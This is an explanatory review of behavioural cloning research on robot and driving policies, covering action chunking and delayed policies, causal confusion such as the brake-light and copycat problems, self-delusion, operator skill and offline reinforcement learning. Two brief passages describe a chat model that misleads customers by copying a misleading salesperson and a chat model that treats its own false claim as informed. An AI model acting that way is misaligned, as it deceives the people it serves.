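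In August 2026, Lazzati and colleagues tested these explanations on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions and used the same networks in different ways. The most informative test used a *delayed policy*, which takes a new observation at every step but acts on an earlier one. With a delay of five steps, the action at step 100 comes from the observation at step 95, and the action at step 101 from the observation at step 96.

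They first trained on half of the demonstrations and predicted the actions in the other half. The predictions were best when the observation was ten steps old, and every delay below 18 steps gave better predictions than the current observation. If the trainers had been Markovian and the observations complete, an older observation could not have contained more information about the next action than the current observation did. The result suggests people's actions depend on the past. But the argument applies to the best possible predictor, and a network trained on 25 demonstrations per task may predict much less well, so the result isn't quite proof.

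The delayed policy also did well when it controlled the robot. It succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 89.2% for carrying out chunks of ten actions and 68.9% for acting on the current observation at every step. The delayed policy predicts each action separately and makes a decision at every step, so chunking's advantage on these tasks can't depend on keeping actions connected or on making fewer decisions.

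In another test of the first explanation, the team had the clone draw a new chunk at every step but use only one action from it. Each draw used the observation from the start of the ten steps. Consecutive actions therefore came from different draws, but the clone still succeeded in 93.5% of runs. However, these policies rarely gave clearly different options for the same observation, so separate draws would mostly have agreed. Keeping actions connected may still matter for a clone that has such options, such as passing a tree on either side.

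The third explanation had some support. A network trained on chunks did better than one trained on single actions, even when both carried out one action at a time. But a network trained only to predict the action five steps after the observation did about as well as a delayed policy taken from a chunk network. The better features seem to help only with the first few actions of a chunk.

According to Lazzati and colleagues, old observations help partly because the clone has had less time to drift away from the trainer's states. They proved that a one-step clone's error can grow like 2ᴴ in the worst case, where H is the horizon. The limit for a clone that uses chunks of k actions is proportional to

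(k + 1)^(H/k),

and it is the same for a policy with a delay of k steps. For 100 steps and k = 10, the two expressions are about 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰. Even the smaller number is useless as a guarantee, but chunking and delay improve it equally. The proof assumes that the clone predicts the later actions accurately from the old observation, and that differences between states don't grow by themselves.

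Two other results suggest that compounding error plays a part. Chunks helped considerably even on several tasks where old observations predicted the trainer's actions no better than current ones. The advantage of chunks over single steps also shrank as the data grew, from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 31 with 25 and 20 with 50.

### A mixture of delays

On Robomimic, another set of simulated tasks, policies with a fixed delay did better than one-step clones but worse than policies that predicted chunks of actions. The table gives success rates in percent from Lazzati and colleagues. The first two rows are averages over sets of tasks, and the other three are for single Robomimic tasks.

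| Task | One step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Chunks from five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Libero-10 (long tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Moving a can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |
| Transport with two arms | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |

The team's explanation is that a chunk works like an *ensemble*, a group of predictors that make different mistakes. During training, the network learns to predict the same action from the current observation, the one before it, and so on. A clone that carries out a chunk of ten actions uses ten of these relationships in turn, while a policy with a fixed delay uses only one.

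To test this, the team had the clone pick one of its last ten observations at random at each step and take the action it had predicted from that observation for the current step. This random-delay policy did nearly as well as chunking, or better, on every task in the table. The team also trained five networks from different random starting weights and used them together, which worked better still but took five times as much training.

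Ensembles usually average their predictions. When Lazzati and colleagues averaged the predictions made with different delays, the average matched the trainers' actions more closely than the chunks did, yet the clone hung up the tool in only 42.2% of runs. With five networks, averaging also did worse on this task than choosing a network at random (74.9% against 86.7%), but it did much better on the transport task (41.5% against 22.8%). A mixture of delays can replace chunking, but it isn't clear why choosing at random sometimes works so much better than averaging.

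The random-delay policy also worked on a real robot arm. The tasks were putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster and putting a piece of sushi in a cup. The team collected 50 demonstrations of each task and ran every method 50 times. The one-step clones did poorly. A fixed delay did better but generally didn't match chunking. Random delays did as well as chunking or slightly better.

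All these robots acted 15 to 20 times a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies could no longer replace chunking, but they improved greatly when the team treated each group of five actions as one. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that this is because people correct visually guided movements only about two to ten times a second, so at 60 actions a second, several consecutive actions belong to the same decision and keeping them together matters.

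### Why acting without looking can be safer

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2025 that predicting actions in chunks can help even when the trainer is Markovian and the clone observes the whole state. They argue that a clone that responds wrongly to its own errors can keep disturbing even a stable system.

For example, suppose a deviation from the right course halves at every step if the clone does nothing, but the clone's correction pushes the wrong way and adds 0.7 times the deviation. If the clone does this at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 each time and is 38 times as large after 20 steps. Now suppose the clone uses chunks of three actions. The first action is the same wrong correction, but the next two make no correction because they are chosen as if the first will work. The deviation is multiplied by 1.2, then by 0.5 twice, so it shrinks to 0.3 times its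 original size before the clone can repeat the error.

In the general result, the clone's error in its own runs is at most a constant times its error on the trainer's states, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The result requires that the system is stable without any control and that the policies don't change abruptly between neighbouring states. The clone's policy also has to be stable in the system as the clone implicitly models it, though this model can be wrong. The chunks have to be long enough, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policies. The clone also has to carry out the chunk, so the guarantee doesn't apply if it predicts ten actions and uses only the first.

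Zhang and colleagues found the same in a simulation of the tool-hanging task. The trainer was a network that always took the same action in the same state, and the clone received the full state. With 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while the number of actions the clone predicted made little difference.

Many robot arms roughly meet the stability condition, because the clone only chooses where the hand should go and a separate, faster controller moves it there. A running figure such as the half-cheetah does not meet it, and predicting actions in chunks made its clones much worse. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while the trainer acts. If half of the runs are noisy, the trainer keeps the system stable, and the system and policies are smooth, then the clone's error is at most proportional to the horizon times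 its error on the recordings. The noise needs no special design, because the system magnifies random pushes most in the directions in which it would magnify the clone's errors. The recordings therefore show most clearly how the trainer corrects the errors that would grow most.

### The trainer's memory or the clone's errors

Zeng and colleagues compared the two main explanations by changing the trainer. For the table-leg task, they wrote a program that acted only on the last two observations, the same input the clone received. They made a second version with human-like habits. It sometimes paused for up to 16 steps and repeated its alignment movements up to three times, according to a hidden count. A person also recorded demonstrations. Each clone learned from 200 demonstrations by one of these trainers, predicted 15 actions at a time and carried out between 1 and 15 of them.

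Clones of the person and of the second program did best with chunks of intermediate length, while clones of the Markovian program did best when they took a new observation after every action. On three other simulated tasks, clones of people again did best with intermediate chunks, and clones of Markovian programs did best with chunks of one action or close to it. People and programs differ in more than memory, so the most convincing comparison is between the two versions of the table-leg program.

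The failures also seemed to result from missing history. Robots hovered over the table leg and lined up with it repeatedly, but never grasped it. In the kitchen task, a robot heading for the light switch suddenly turned towards a knob and hit something.

Measures against compounding error had less effect on the best chunk length. With only 100 demonstrations, clones of the Markovian program did best with chunks of four actions, so compounding error mattered when data was scarce. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, more data shifted the best length only slightly. Zeng and colleagues also ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, each adding 40 corrections. This shifted the best length slightly for the Markovian program and not noticeably for the non-Markovian one, whose corrections contained the same pauses and repetitions as its demonstrations.

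Lazzati and colleagues also tested π0.5, and some of its results fit this explanation. On one set of Libero tasks, their own one-step clone succeeded in 58.1% of runs and their chunked clone in 91.6%. The figures for π0.5 were 96.7% and 97.8%. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that π0.5 needed chunks less because its developers had removed pauses from the training data. But π0.5 also had far more pre-training, which may have made it more robust.

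In all three studies, success depended heavily on how many of the predicted actions the clone carried out before looking again, even when the network's training stayed the same. Learning to predict several actions therefore can't fully explain the benefit of chunks. Lazzati and colleagues credit much of the benefit to acting on older observations. Zeng and colleagues think that long chunks help mainly by keeping the clone to one plan when it has too little history to tell which plan the trainer was following. All three teams accept that both the trainer's memory and compounding error can matter, but they disagree about which matters more. The amount of data probably explains part of the disagreement. Lazzati and colleagues found almost no correlation across tasks between how much a delay improved predictions and how much chunks improved success. But they averaged the prediction error over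 whole runs, and a pause of a few frames may hardly affect that average even if it decides whether the robot succeeds.

The tool-hanging result is still hard for Zeng and colleagues to explain, because Zhang and colleagues used a Markovian trainer and still found a large benefit. Zeng and colleagues suggest that there was too little data, or that keeping only the trainer's successful runs (about 70% of all runs) made the remaining actions non-Markovian. The second suggestion seems weak, because discarding runs doesn't change which action a deterministic trainer takes in a given state. It would be useful to train delayed policies on 1,000 demonstrations by the Markovian table-leg program, because if a delay still helped, the trainer's memory could not be the reason.

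If missing history is the main problem, giving the clone more history should make long chunks unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues also tested this, and on the table-leg task with human demonstrations, clones that received the last 16 or 20 observations did best when they carried out only one or two actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations by the non-Markovian program, the best clones with a long history succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best clone with two observations.

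They also tested two real tasks with two-armed robots, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. Each combination of history and chunk length had 20 trials. With a history of two observations, carrying out eight actions at a time worked best, with 15 successes for the pill and 16 for the paper. With eight observations, carrying out two actions at a time worked best, with 18 and 17. The differences in success are too small to mean much, but on both tasks the best chunk length was shorter with the longer history.

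A longer history can make a policy worse. With 12 observations, the best results on both real tasks fell to 15 successes. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, success fell substantially as the history grew in one of two simulators. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a full history usually do very poorly in practice, which they attribute to the demonstrations containing only a few of the enormous number of possible histories. A clone that receives its own recent past can also learn to repeat what it has just been doing.

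## Copying misleading cues instead of reasons

C4.5 learned from 2,513 examples in the 1992 flight logs to set full thrust if the airspeed is above 127 knots. An aircraft flying that fast in the recordings generally had its throttle fully open, but the pilot had opened the throttle first, and the thrust had then accelerated the aircraft. If the aircraft needs full thrust to reach 127 knots, a clone that follows this rule will never reach that speed.

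The event-based log probably strengthened the correlation. Once the pilot opened the throttle, every movement of the stick added an entry that paired full thrust with a high speed.

Sammut and colleagues obtained a more sensible rule by pruning heavily, which cuts branches that few examples support. This can work when the misleading cue sorts only a small group of entries. It doesn't work in general, because C4.5 counts examples and has no information about which of two things caused the other. Pruning keeps a misleading cue that agrees with thousands of entries, and it may remove the correct test if that test matters in only a few.

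### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of this problem. A clone learns to drive from pictures showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The clone learns to brake when the light is on. A second clone learns from the same pictures with the dashboard covered, so it has to react to a pedestrian in the road. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, even though the first received more information.

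*Causal confusion* occurs when a clone relies on cues that did not prompt the trainer's actions. It arises because, in the recordings, those cues predict the actions about as well as the cues that prompted them.

An invented example shows how hard it may be to tell from the recordings which cue matters. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for five obstacles, each in view for 20 frames. The light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame.

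| | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in view (driver brakes) | 5 frames | 95 frames |
| No obstacle (driver doesn't brake) | 895 frames | 5 frames |

The rule "brake if there is an obstacle" is right in every frame, while "brake if the light is on" is wrong in ten, which makes it 99% accurate. If the network overlooks obstacles in more than 1% of frames, it will make fewer errors by relying on the light, both in training and on held-out recordings. But a clone that relies on the light will never brake on the road, because the light starts off and only the clone's own braking could switch it on.

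If the camera takes each picture just after the driver's foot has moved, the light matches the braking in every frame. The recordings then lack the ten frames that distinguished the two rules, and making more recordings in the same way won't supply any.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks by adding the trainer's previous action to the observation. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, the action appeared as a small symbol in the picture. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and Hopper, a one-legged hopping figure, it was added to the list of numbers the clone observed. The trainers were programs that had learned by reinforcement learning. Clones that received the extra cue needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of those without it, or never matched it. In Pong, they had a lower error on held-out demonstrations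 but scored fewer points.

### Finding the right cue by acting

A standard statistical test failed to separate the real causes from the irrelevant cue when De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar. The test measures how much information each cue adds about the next action when the previous state and action are already known. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, while the irrelevant cue added 0.027. The test fails because the simulator calculates each state exactly from the one before, so the new state contains no new information.

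Their remedy was to try out the competing explanations:

1. Describe the observation by a list of n features. For the Atari games, a separate network compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random selection of features from it, and tell it which ones are hidden. The result is a separate policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible selections, over a billion when n is 30.
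3. Let the clone perform the task with different selections and note the total reward of each run.
4. Estimate from these rewards how much each feature helps or harms, and keep the selection that comes out best.

The fourth step makes the search feasible by assuming that the effects of the features add up. After a few dozen runs on MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the true causes and performed almost as well as the clones without the extra cue. GAIL, an imitation method that relies on practice, needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. On Pong, the selected features included the ball and paddles but not the symbol.

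However, the method needs a reward and practice runs, which plain cloning does not. De Haan and colleagues also tested a version that asks the trainer for the right action in the states where the competing policies disagree most. It needed far fewer answers than DAgger on MountainCar and Hopper but didn't work on the Atari games. Both versions depend on features that separate causes from irrelevant cues, and the results got worse when the team mixed MountainCar's three input numbers together. De Haan and colleagues planted the misleading cue themselves, and they acknowledge that realistic cases remained unsolved.

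A less intrusive experiment changes only how a run begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the starting state to find out which features to hide from the policy, without using a reward or asking the trainer anything further. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that causes the trainer's actions. It does need well-separated features, and they tested it only on small problems, a pole and cart and a simple simulated arm.

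### Repeating the last action

In most recordings, the trainer usually repeats the previous action. A driver waiting at a red light keeps a foot on the brake for hundreds of frames and changes to the throttle in one. On this recording, a policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only in that one frame. In a real car, it would wait at the light forever, because it would be repeating its own braking instead of copying a trainer who eventually drives off.

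Removing past actions from the clone's input doesn't necessarily help, because two consecutive images may show that the car isn't moving, which is nearly as informative as the past actions. De Haan and colleagues cite earlier driving experiments by Wang and others, in which a clone that received the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't. But on the road, the clone that received the path got only about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

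The car's current speed can be enough to cause this problem. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained clones in the simulator CARLA on up to 100 hours of driving by a program with exact knowledge of the traffic. Each clone received one camera picture, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later. Some clones learned this as a rule, so after stopping they didn't start again, even on an empty road. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*.

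More data made it worse in some conditions. The table compares clones trained on 10 and 100 hours, all from one town.

| Test | Reached the goal: 10 h | 100 h | Ran out of time: 10 h | 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same town, empty | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New town, empty | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather, empty | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |
| New town and new weather, regular traffic | 57% | 43% | 6% | 28% |

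The pattern is uneven, since the clone with more data did slightly better in the new town with familiar weather. Perhaps the clone relies on its speed when the picture is too unfamiliar to be much use. Chance also plays a part, because two clones with the same data and settings could differ considerably depending on the random seed. One tended to hit other cars, and another often stopped for no reason. But in a separate set of tests, averaged over four training runs each, stationary cars also became more common as the data grew.

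As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the picture. It then had to learn which features of the scene go with speed, such as a clear road or a green light. Some cars still stayed stationary, but in the new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

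Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named the wider failure the *copycat problem* and measured it by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. If clones merely continued what they were doing, their actions should be easier to predict than the trainer's, and they were in all six simulated bodies tested. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the trainer and 0.0011 for the clone. More predictable clones tended to earn less reward, and some half-cheetah clones never started to run.

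One remedy adds a second network that opposes the clone during training. The clone's first layers turn the observations into features, and the second network is trained to predict the previous action from them. The first layers are trained to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the clone needs to predict the next one, because the two are usually similar. The second network therefore also receives the next action, so the first layers only have to remove what the two actions don't share. Adding some noise to the features removes further detail.

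On the two-legged Walker2d, the average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with the trainer's 2,428. On Hopper it rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with the trainer's 1,780. On the humanoid it rose only from 565 to 671, compared with the trainer's 4,963. On Hopper, a version without the added noise predicted held-out actions with ten times the error of the ordinary clone, yet earned more than twice the reward. The method did not improve results significantly when the observations were pictures, which is a serious limitation for cars and robots.

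Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a rough condition for when the shortcut wins. Let ε be the share of frames in which the trainer's action changes, and count a wrong prediction in such a frame as an error of 1. Repeating the last action then has an average error of ε, so training prefers it to a policy that drives well if

error of the good policy on the recordings > ε.

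Suppose the action changes in one frame out of 200, so ε is 0.5%, and the good policy has an error of 1% because obstacles are hard to recognise. Training will produce the copycat, since its error is lower. If the frames with a change count ten times as much, the copycat's error rises to 4.8%, while the good policy's stays at about 1% if its mistakes are spread evenly. The method uses a small network to predict each action from the earlier ones, and gives more weight to the frames where the prediction fails. This improved driving in CARLA and also worked on simulated bodies observed through a camera.

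A cruder approach is to hide the history in some training examples. Bansal and others removed the car's past positions from half of the training examples for their driving system, *ChauffeurNet*, according to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025). De Haan and colleagues found that a related method performed clearly worse than their own on most of their tasks.

Diffusion policies may have the opposite fault. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated robot tasks. Regression clones' actions were again easier to predict than the trainers'. Diffusion clones' actions were much harder to predict, with an error about 10 to 100 times as large, even though the clones received 16 past observations. Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies make too little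 use of the past, but some of the difference could also come from the random draws that diffusion uses to choose an action.

Their remedy is almost the reverse of Wen and colleagues'. The network has to predict past actions along with future ones, so it can't discard them. During a run, the clone can also draw several candidates and choose the one whose predicted past actions best match those it actually took. On average, this tripled the success of diffusion policies with a long history. Whether a clone should be steered towards or away from its past actions therefore seems to depend on how it represents actions. According to *BPP* (2026), most of the best robot policies still act on the current observation alone, because adding history so often makes them worse. *BPP* also warns that copying is only one of the accidental patterns a long history can contain.

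### When the trainer knew something the clone doesn't

In the cases so far, the clone's observations included the right cue. Sometimes they leave it out, as the 1992 logs left out the pilots' aiming point. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning can still match the trainer's performance if nothing outside the clone's observations influences both the trainer's choice and the outcome.

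A trainer with extra knowledge also never has to look for it. A trainer who knows which drawer holds the key opens that drawer, so the demonstrations contain no search. Song and colleagues list this among the known failures of copying a trainer with complete information, because the clone gets no examples of actions taken only to gather information.

A clone with a memory faces a further problem, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls *self-delusion*. In its simplest example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The trainer knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so a model of the recordings learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize, which is true when the trainer chooses. But the clone picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as if an informed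 person had made it.

The damage is greater when the clone makes many choices in a row. Another of their examples has five gambling machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The trainer knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The clone has to infer the best machine from what has happened so far.

Say the clone happens to play machine 3 and loses. Compared with any other machine, the odds that machine 3 is the best should fall by a factor of 0.25/0.75, or one third. But in the recordings, a choice of machine 3 is also evidence for it, since the trainer is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. A clone that counts its own choice in this way calculates

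new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2 × old odds.

So losing on machine 3 makes the clone more confident in it:

| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability that it is the best, if the clone's choices count as evidence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with each way of calculating. When the clone's own choices counted as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it played the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When only the results counted as evidence, the clone chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds of every run.

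From outside, this looks like the copycat problem, because the clone keeps repeating itself. But this clone has learned the trainer's behaviour perfectly rather than a poor shortcut, so Ortega and colleagues argue that the error remains however capable the model is and however much data it has. A similar error can occur in conversation. If a chat model wrongly writes that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it then predicts the next sentence as if someone who had read the menu had written that claim.

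They proposed training the clone by letting it act while the informed trainer supplies the right action at each step, much as in DAgger. The clone then learns that its own earlier choices carry no information about the hidden fact. They considered the general problem unsolved when only recordings are available. They also expected the effect to be negligible when the observations soon reveal what the trainer knew, as they do in many tasks. For example, a driver's destination is hidden from the camera, but a clone that receives the instruction "turn left" does not need to guess it.

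### Whether larger models and data sets help

Yue and colleagues, who trained game-playing clones, ran the most direct recent test. They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem, in which each network observed an obstacle signal, a brake light from the previous frame and three random numbers. They scored each network by comparing how likely it was to brake when there was an obstacle but no light with how likely it was to brake when there was a light but no obstacle. All the networks with more than one layer came to rely on the obstacle, and deeper ones did so faster. A single-layer network made no progress, although it could have represented the correct rule.

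They then trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.2 billion weights, on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of play. These models received the player's earlier actions as well as the pictures, so a model could just continue what the player had been doing. To measure this, the team replaced about half of the pictures with pictures from other scenes in the same game and left the actions unchanged. The score was how much the model's predictions changed, so a model that only copied earlier actions would score zero.

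The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, but on the smallest data set, about 30 million frames, larger models did not reliably score higher. Yue and colleagues had seen severe copying in early models trained on little data. A separate small network that worked out the individual key presses also helped to reduce it. The team kept past actions in the input because they helped the clones hold keys down for realistic lengths of time.

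This is good evidence that large clones respond more to what is on the screen, but weaker evidence that they respond to the right things, because a model that reacts to the colour of a wall would also score well. The score also kept rising after models had begun to memorise their training data. In actual play, human judges preferred the larger models, but on a simple hovercraft course the largest averaged only 4.3 seconds per lap faster than the smallest (36.8 against 41.1), and the smallest model's times varied by about nine seconds.

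Similarly, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that more demonstrations greatly reduced the harm a long history did to robot policies, though the number needed depended on the movement's difficulty and the network's design.

*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained clones for a table-top game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. With 60 times as much data, the clones touched the ball more often and reacted more like the trainer, but their results in the game didn't improve. The network had only two layers of 64 units, so it may have been too small to benefit from the extra data. The failure the paper describes is also mainly compounding error, in which the peg drifts to the wall and stays there.

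*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a failure that more data can't fix. Part of its network could reproduce one term of the training target exactly by copying its own input, so the shortcut was a perfect solution to the imitation problem. The paper also lists robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's position and ignore the written instruction. It says the only general fix so far is to ask the trainer again, which is expensive, and that otherwise each such failure has needed its own fix. It also notes that some researchers reject the label "causal confusion" and blame the way a clone's actions change its later observations. The two explanations overlap a good deal, since a misleading cue does little harm until the clone's own actions break the link between that cue and the right one.

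The results disagree less than they seem to. In the toy problem, some frames showed an obstacle without a light, so the data distinguished the two cues and a better network learned the right one sooner. More driving of the same kind doesn't raise the share of such frames. It can help only by making the good policy more accurate, until its error falls below that of the shortcut, and a larger network helps in the same way. This probably explains why Yue and colleagues saw steady gains with varied games and large models, while Codevilla and colleagues, with one town and a much smaller network, got more stationary cars. If no recorded frames separate the cues, or the trainer acted on something the clone never observes, more recordings of the same kind won't solve the problem.

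## What the clone inherits from its trainer, and what is added to go further

Behavioural cloning fits the same policy to a trainer's recorded actions whatever the trainer was trying to do, because its training penalty only compares the clone's actions with the trainer's. For example, if a trainer records a thousand runs in which a robot arm knocks cups off a table, the clone learns the same policy whether the trainer meant to break the cups or was trying to clear the table and failed.

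With unlimited recordings, the average log loss in a state s has two parts:

average of −log π(a | s) = (a part that depends only on the trainer) + D(trainer ‖ π).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the trainer's. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so an exact copy of the trainer gets the best possible score. Neither part contains a reward, so if every good outcome became a bad one and the recorded actions stayed the same, the fitted policy would stay the same too.

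The clone copies its trainer's slowness, bad goals and habitual mistakes. For example, a chat model trained to copy a salesperson who misleads customers gets the lowest loss by misleading them too.

### Skilled and unskilled operators

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how much the trainer's skill matters. Their collection, known as robomimic, includes demonstrations by six people who remotely controlled a simulated robot arm. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In the Square task, the arm must pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The table shows the clones' success rates on this task, in percent.

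| Demonstrations | Clone without memory | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by the experienced pair | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 by the inexperienced pair | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Both sets together | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 200 by one other experienced operator | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Adding the inexperienced pair's recordings made the clone without memory worse and the clone with memory better. Perhaps the clone with memory could use the preceding steps to identify which kind of operator it was imitating. Either way, 200 demonstrations by one skilled person produced a better clone than 200 from the mixed group.

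Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used the same recordings to measure how much of this gap came from slowness. The inexperienced operators took 1.93 times as long per demonstration as the experienced ones, and the benchmark stops each test after 25 seconds. With that limit, clones with memory needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the inexperienced pair as from the experienced pair to reach the same success rate. With a 100-second limit, they needed only 1.11 times as many. For clones trained on 100 demonstrations, the longer limit raised the success rate from 35% to 52% for the inexperienced pair, but only from 55% to 57% for the experienced pair.

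The clones of the slower operators could mostly do the task, but slowly. In runs that needed only one grasp, they took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success as clones of the experienced pair. The ratio for the operators themselves was 1.74. But slowness doesn't explain the whole difference. When the task was to move a can between bins, the two groups of clones differed by a factor of 1.88 at 25 seconds and still by 1.61 at 100 seconds.

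Mixing the groups had a cost of its own. If each inexperienced demonstration is worth 1/1.55 of an experienced one, a half-and-half collection should need

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.55) = 1.22

times as many demonstrations as one from the experienced pair alone. It needed 13% more than that, or about 1.38 times as many. With 100 demonstrations and the 100-second limit, clones of the mixture even did worse than clones of the inexperienced pair alone (47% against 52%). This is compatible with the robomimic table, where the second group's recordings were an addition. Guo and colleagues kept the total the same, so each inexperienced demonstration replaced an experienced one.

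Mixing demonstrations from different operators may hurt a clone more because their styles differ than because their skills do. In a smaller test with 40 demonstrations, clones that each learned from one experienced operator did better than a clone that learned from both. When data is scarce, the 1992 practice of building a separate autopilot for each pilot still seems sensible.

### Filtering and labelling

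A simple remedy is to throw out the worst recordings. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reviews this work and cites robomimic's finding that filtering can improve a clone significantly. But it is hard to recognise bad recordings without a person watching them all. Earlier researchers linked success to the length of the robot's path and to jerk, the abruptness of its movements, but tested these measures only on fairly simple tasks. Filtering can also remove useful variety, as it did for the aerobatics clone that would begin its manoeuvre only at high speed.

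Physical Intelligence keeps the poor recordings and labels them. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general robot policy whose input includes the written instruction, the length of the recorded run, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that point. The policy learns to act badly when the quality score is 1 and well when it is 5. In use, it always receives a score of 5, a "no mistake" label, and a run length near the short end of those in the recordings.

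To test this, Ai and colleagues sorted their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained separate policies on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on the full set, with and without labels. Adding the poorer recordings could make the policy worse without labels, but with them it kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell.

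Training π0.7 is still behavioural cloning, because the policy learns to predict recorded actions. The information about outcomes comes from the people who scored the recordings and marked the mistakes.

### Learning from rewards in the same recordings

*Offline reinforcement learning* uses recordings that contain rewards as well as states and actions. It estimates which actions lead to more reward, without any practice runs. In principle, it can combine the good parts of different recordings. Suppose one person walks straight to the middle of a maze and then gets lost, while another wanders to the middle and then walks straight out. A program that learns from rewards can join the two good halves, while a clone also learns the wandering.

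In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared what can be guaranteed for each method. If a run can earn at most one point in total, the loss compared with the best policy is at most roughly

cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N.

H is the horizon, S the number of possible states and N the number of recorded steps. C describes how well the recordings cover what the best policy would do. It equals 1 if the recordings come from the best policy, and it grows as they depart from it. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

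The first term in cloning's upper limit doesn't contain N, so more data can't reduce it. With H = 20, S = 50 and a nearly perfect trainer (C = 1.01), the upper limits after 10,000 recorded steps are 0.20 for cloning and 0.42 for offline reinforcement learning. After a million steps, they are 0.10 and 0.03. Because these are upper limits, they don't prove which method will do better on a given task.

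If the trainer is perfect and the task has no helpful structure, neither method can improve on the other in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues identify several conditions that favour learning from rewards:

- The reward is sparse, for example a single point for success at the end.
- Only a few states are critical, meaning that the policy has to act exactly as the trainer would. In an open room many directions lead to the door, and only the doorway requires precision.
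- The recordings are noisy and the task is long. Here, learning from enough poor data can even beat cloning an expert.

In their experiments with mazes, Atari games and simulated robots, offline reinforcement learning outperformed cloning under these conditions when carefully tuned. But the theory assumes that a clone acts at random in any state missing from its data. Real networks generalise, so the theory may make cloning look worse than it is, although it also assumes that offline reinforcement learning can't generalise.

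The robomimic results were much less favourable to learning from rewards. Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the arm put the can in the right bin, and in the other it threw the can away. This task should be easy for a program that uses rewards. BCQ and CQL, two standard offline methods, succeeded in 44.7% and 6.0% of tests, while the clone with memory, which received no rewards, succeeded in 70.0%. IRIS, which combines imitation with estimates of value, reached 75.3%. On recordings made by programs instead of people, BCQ did better than cloning.

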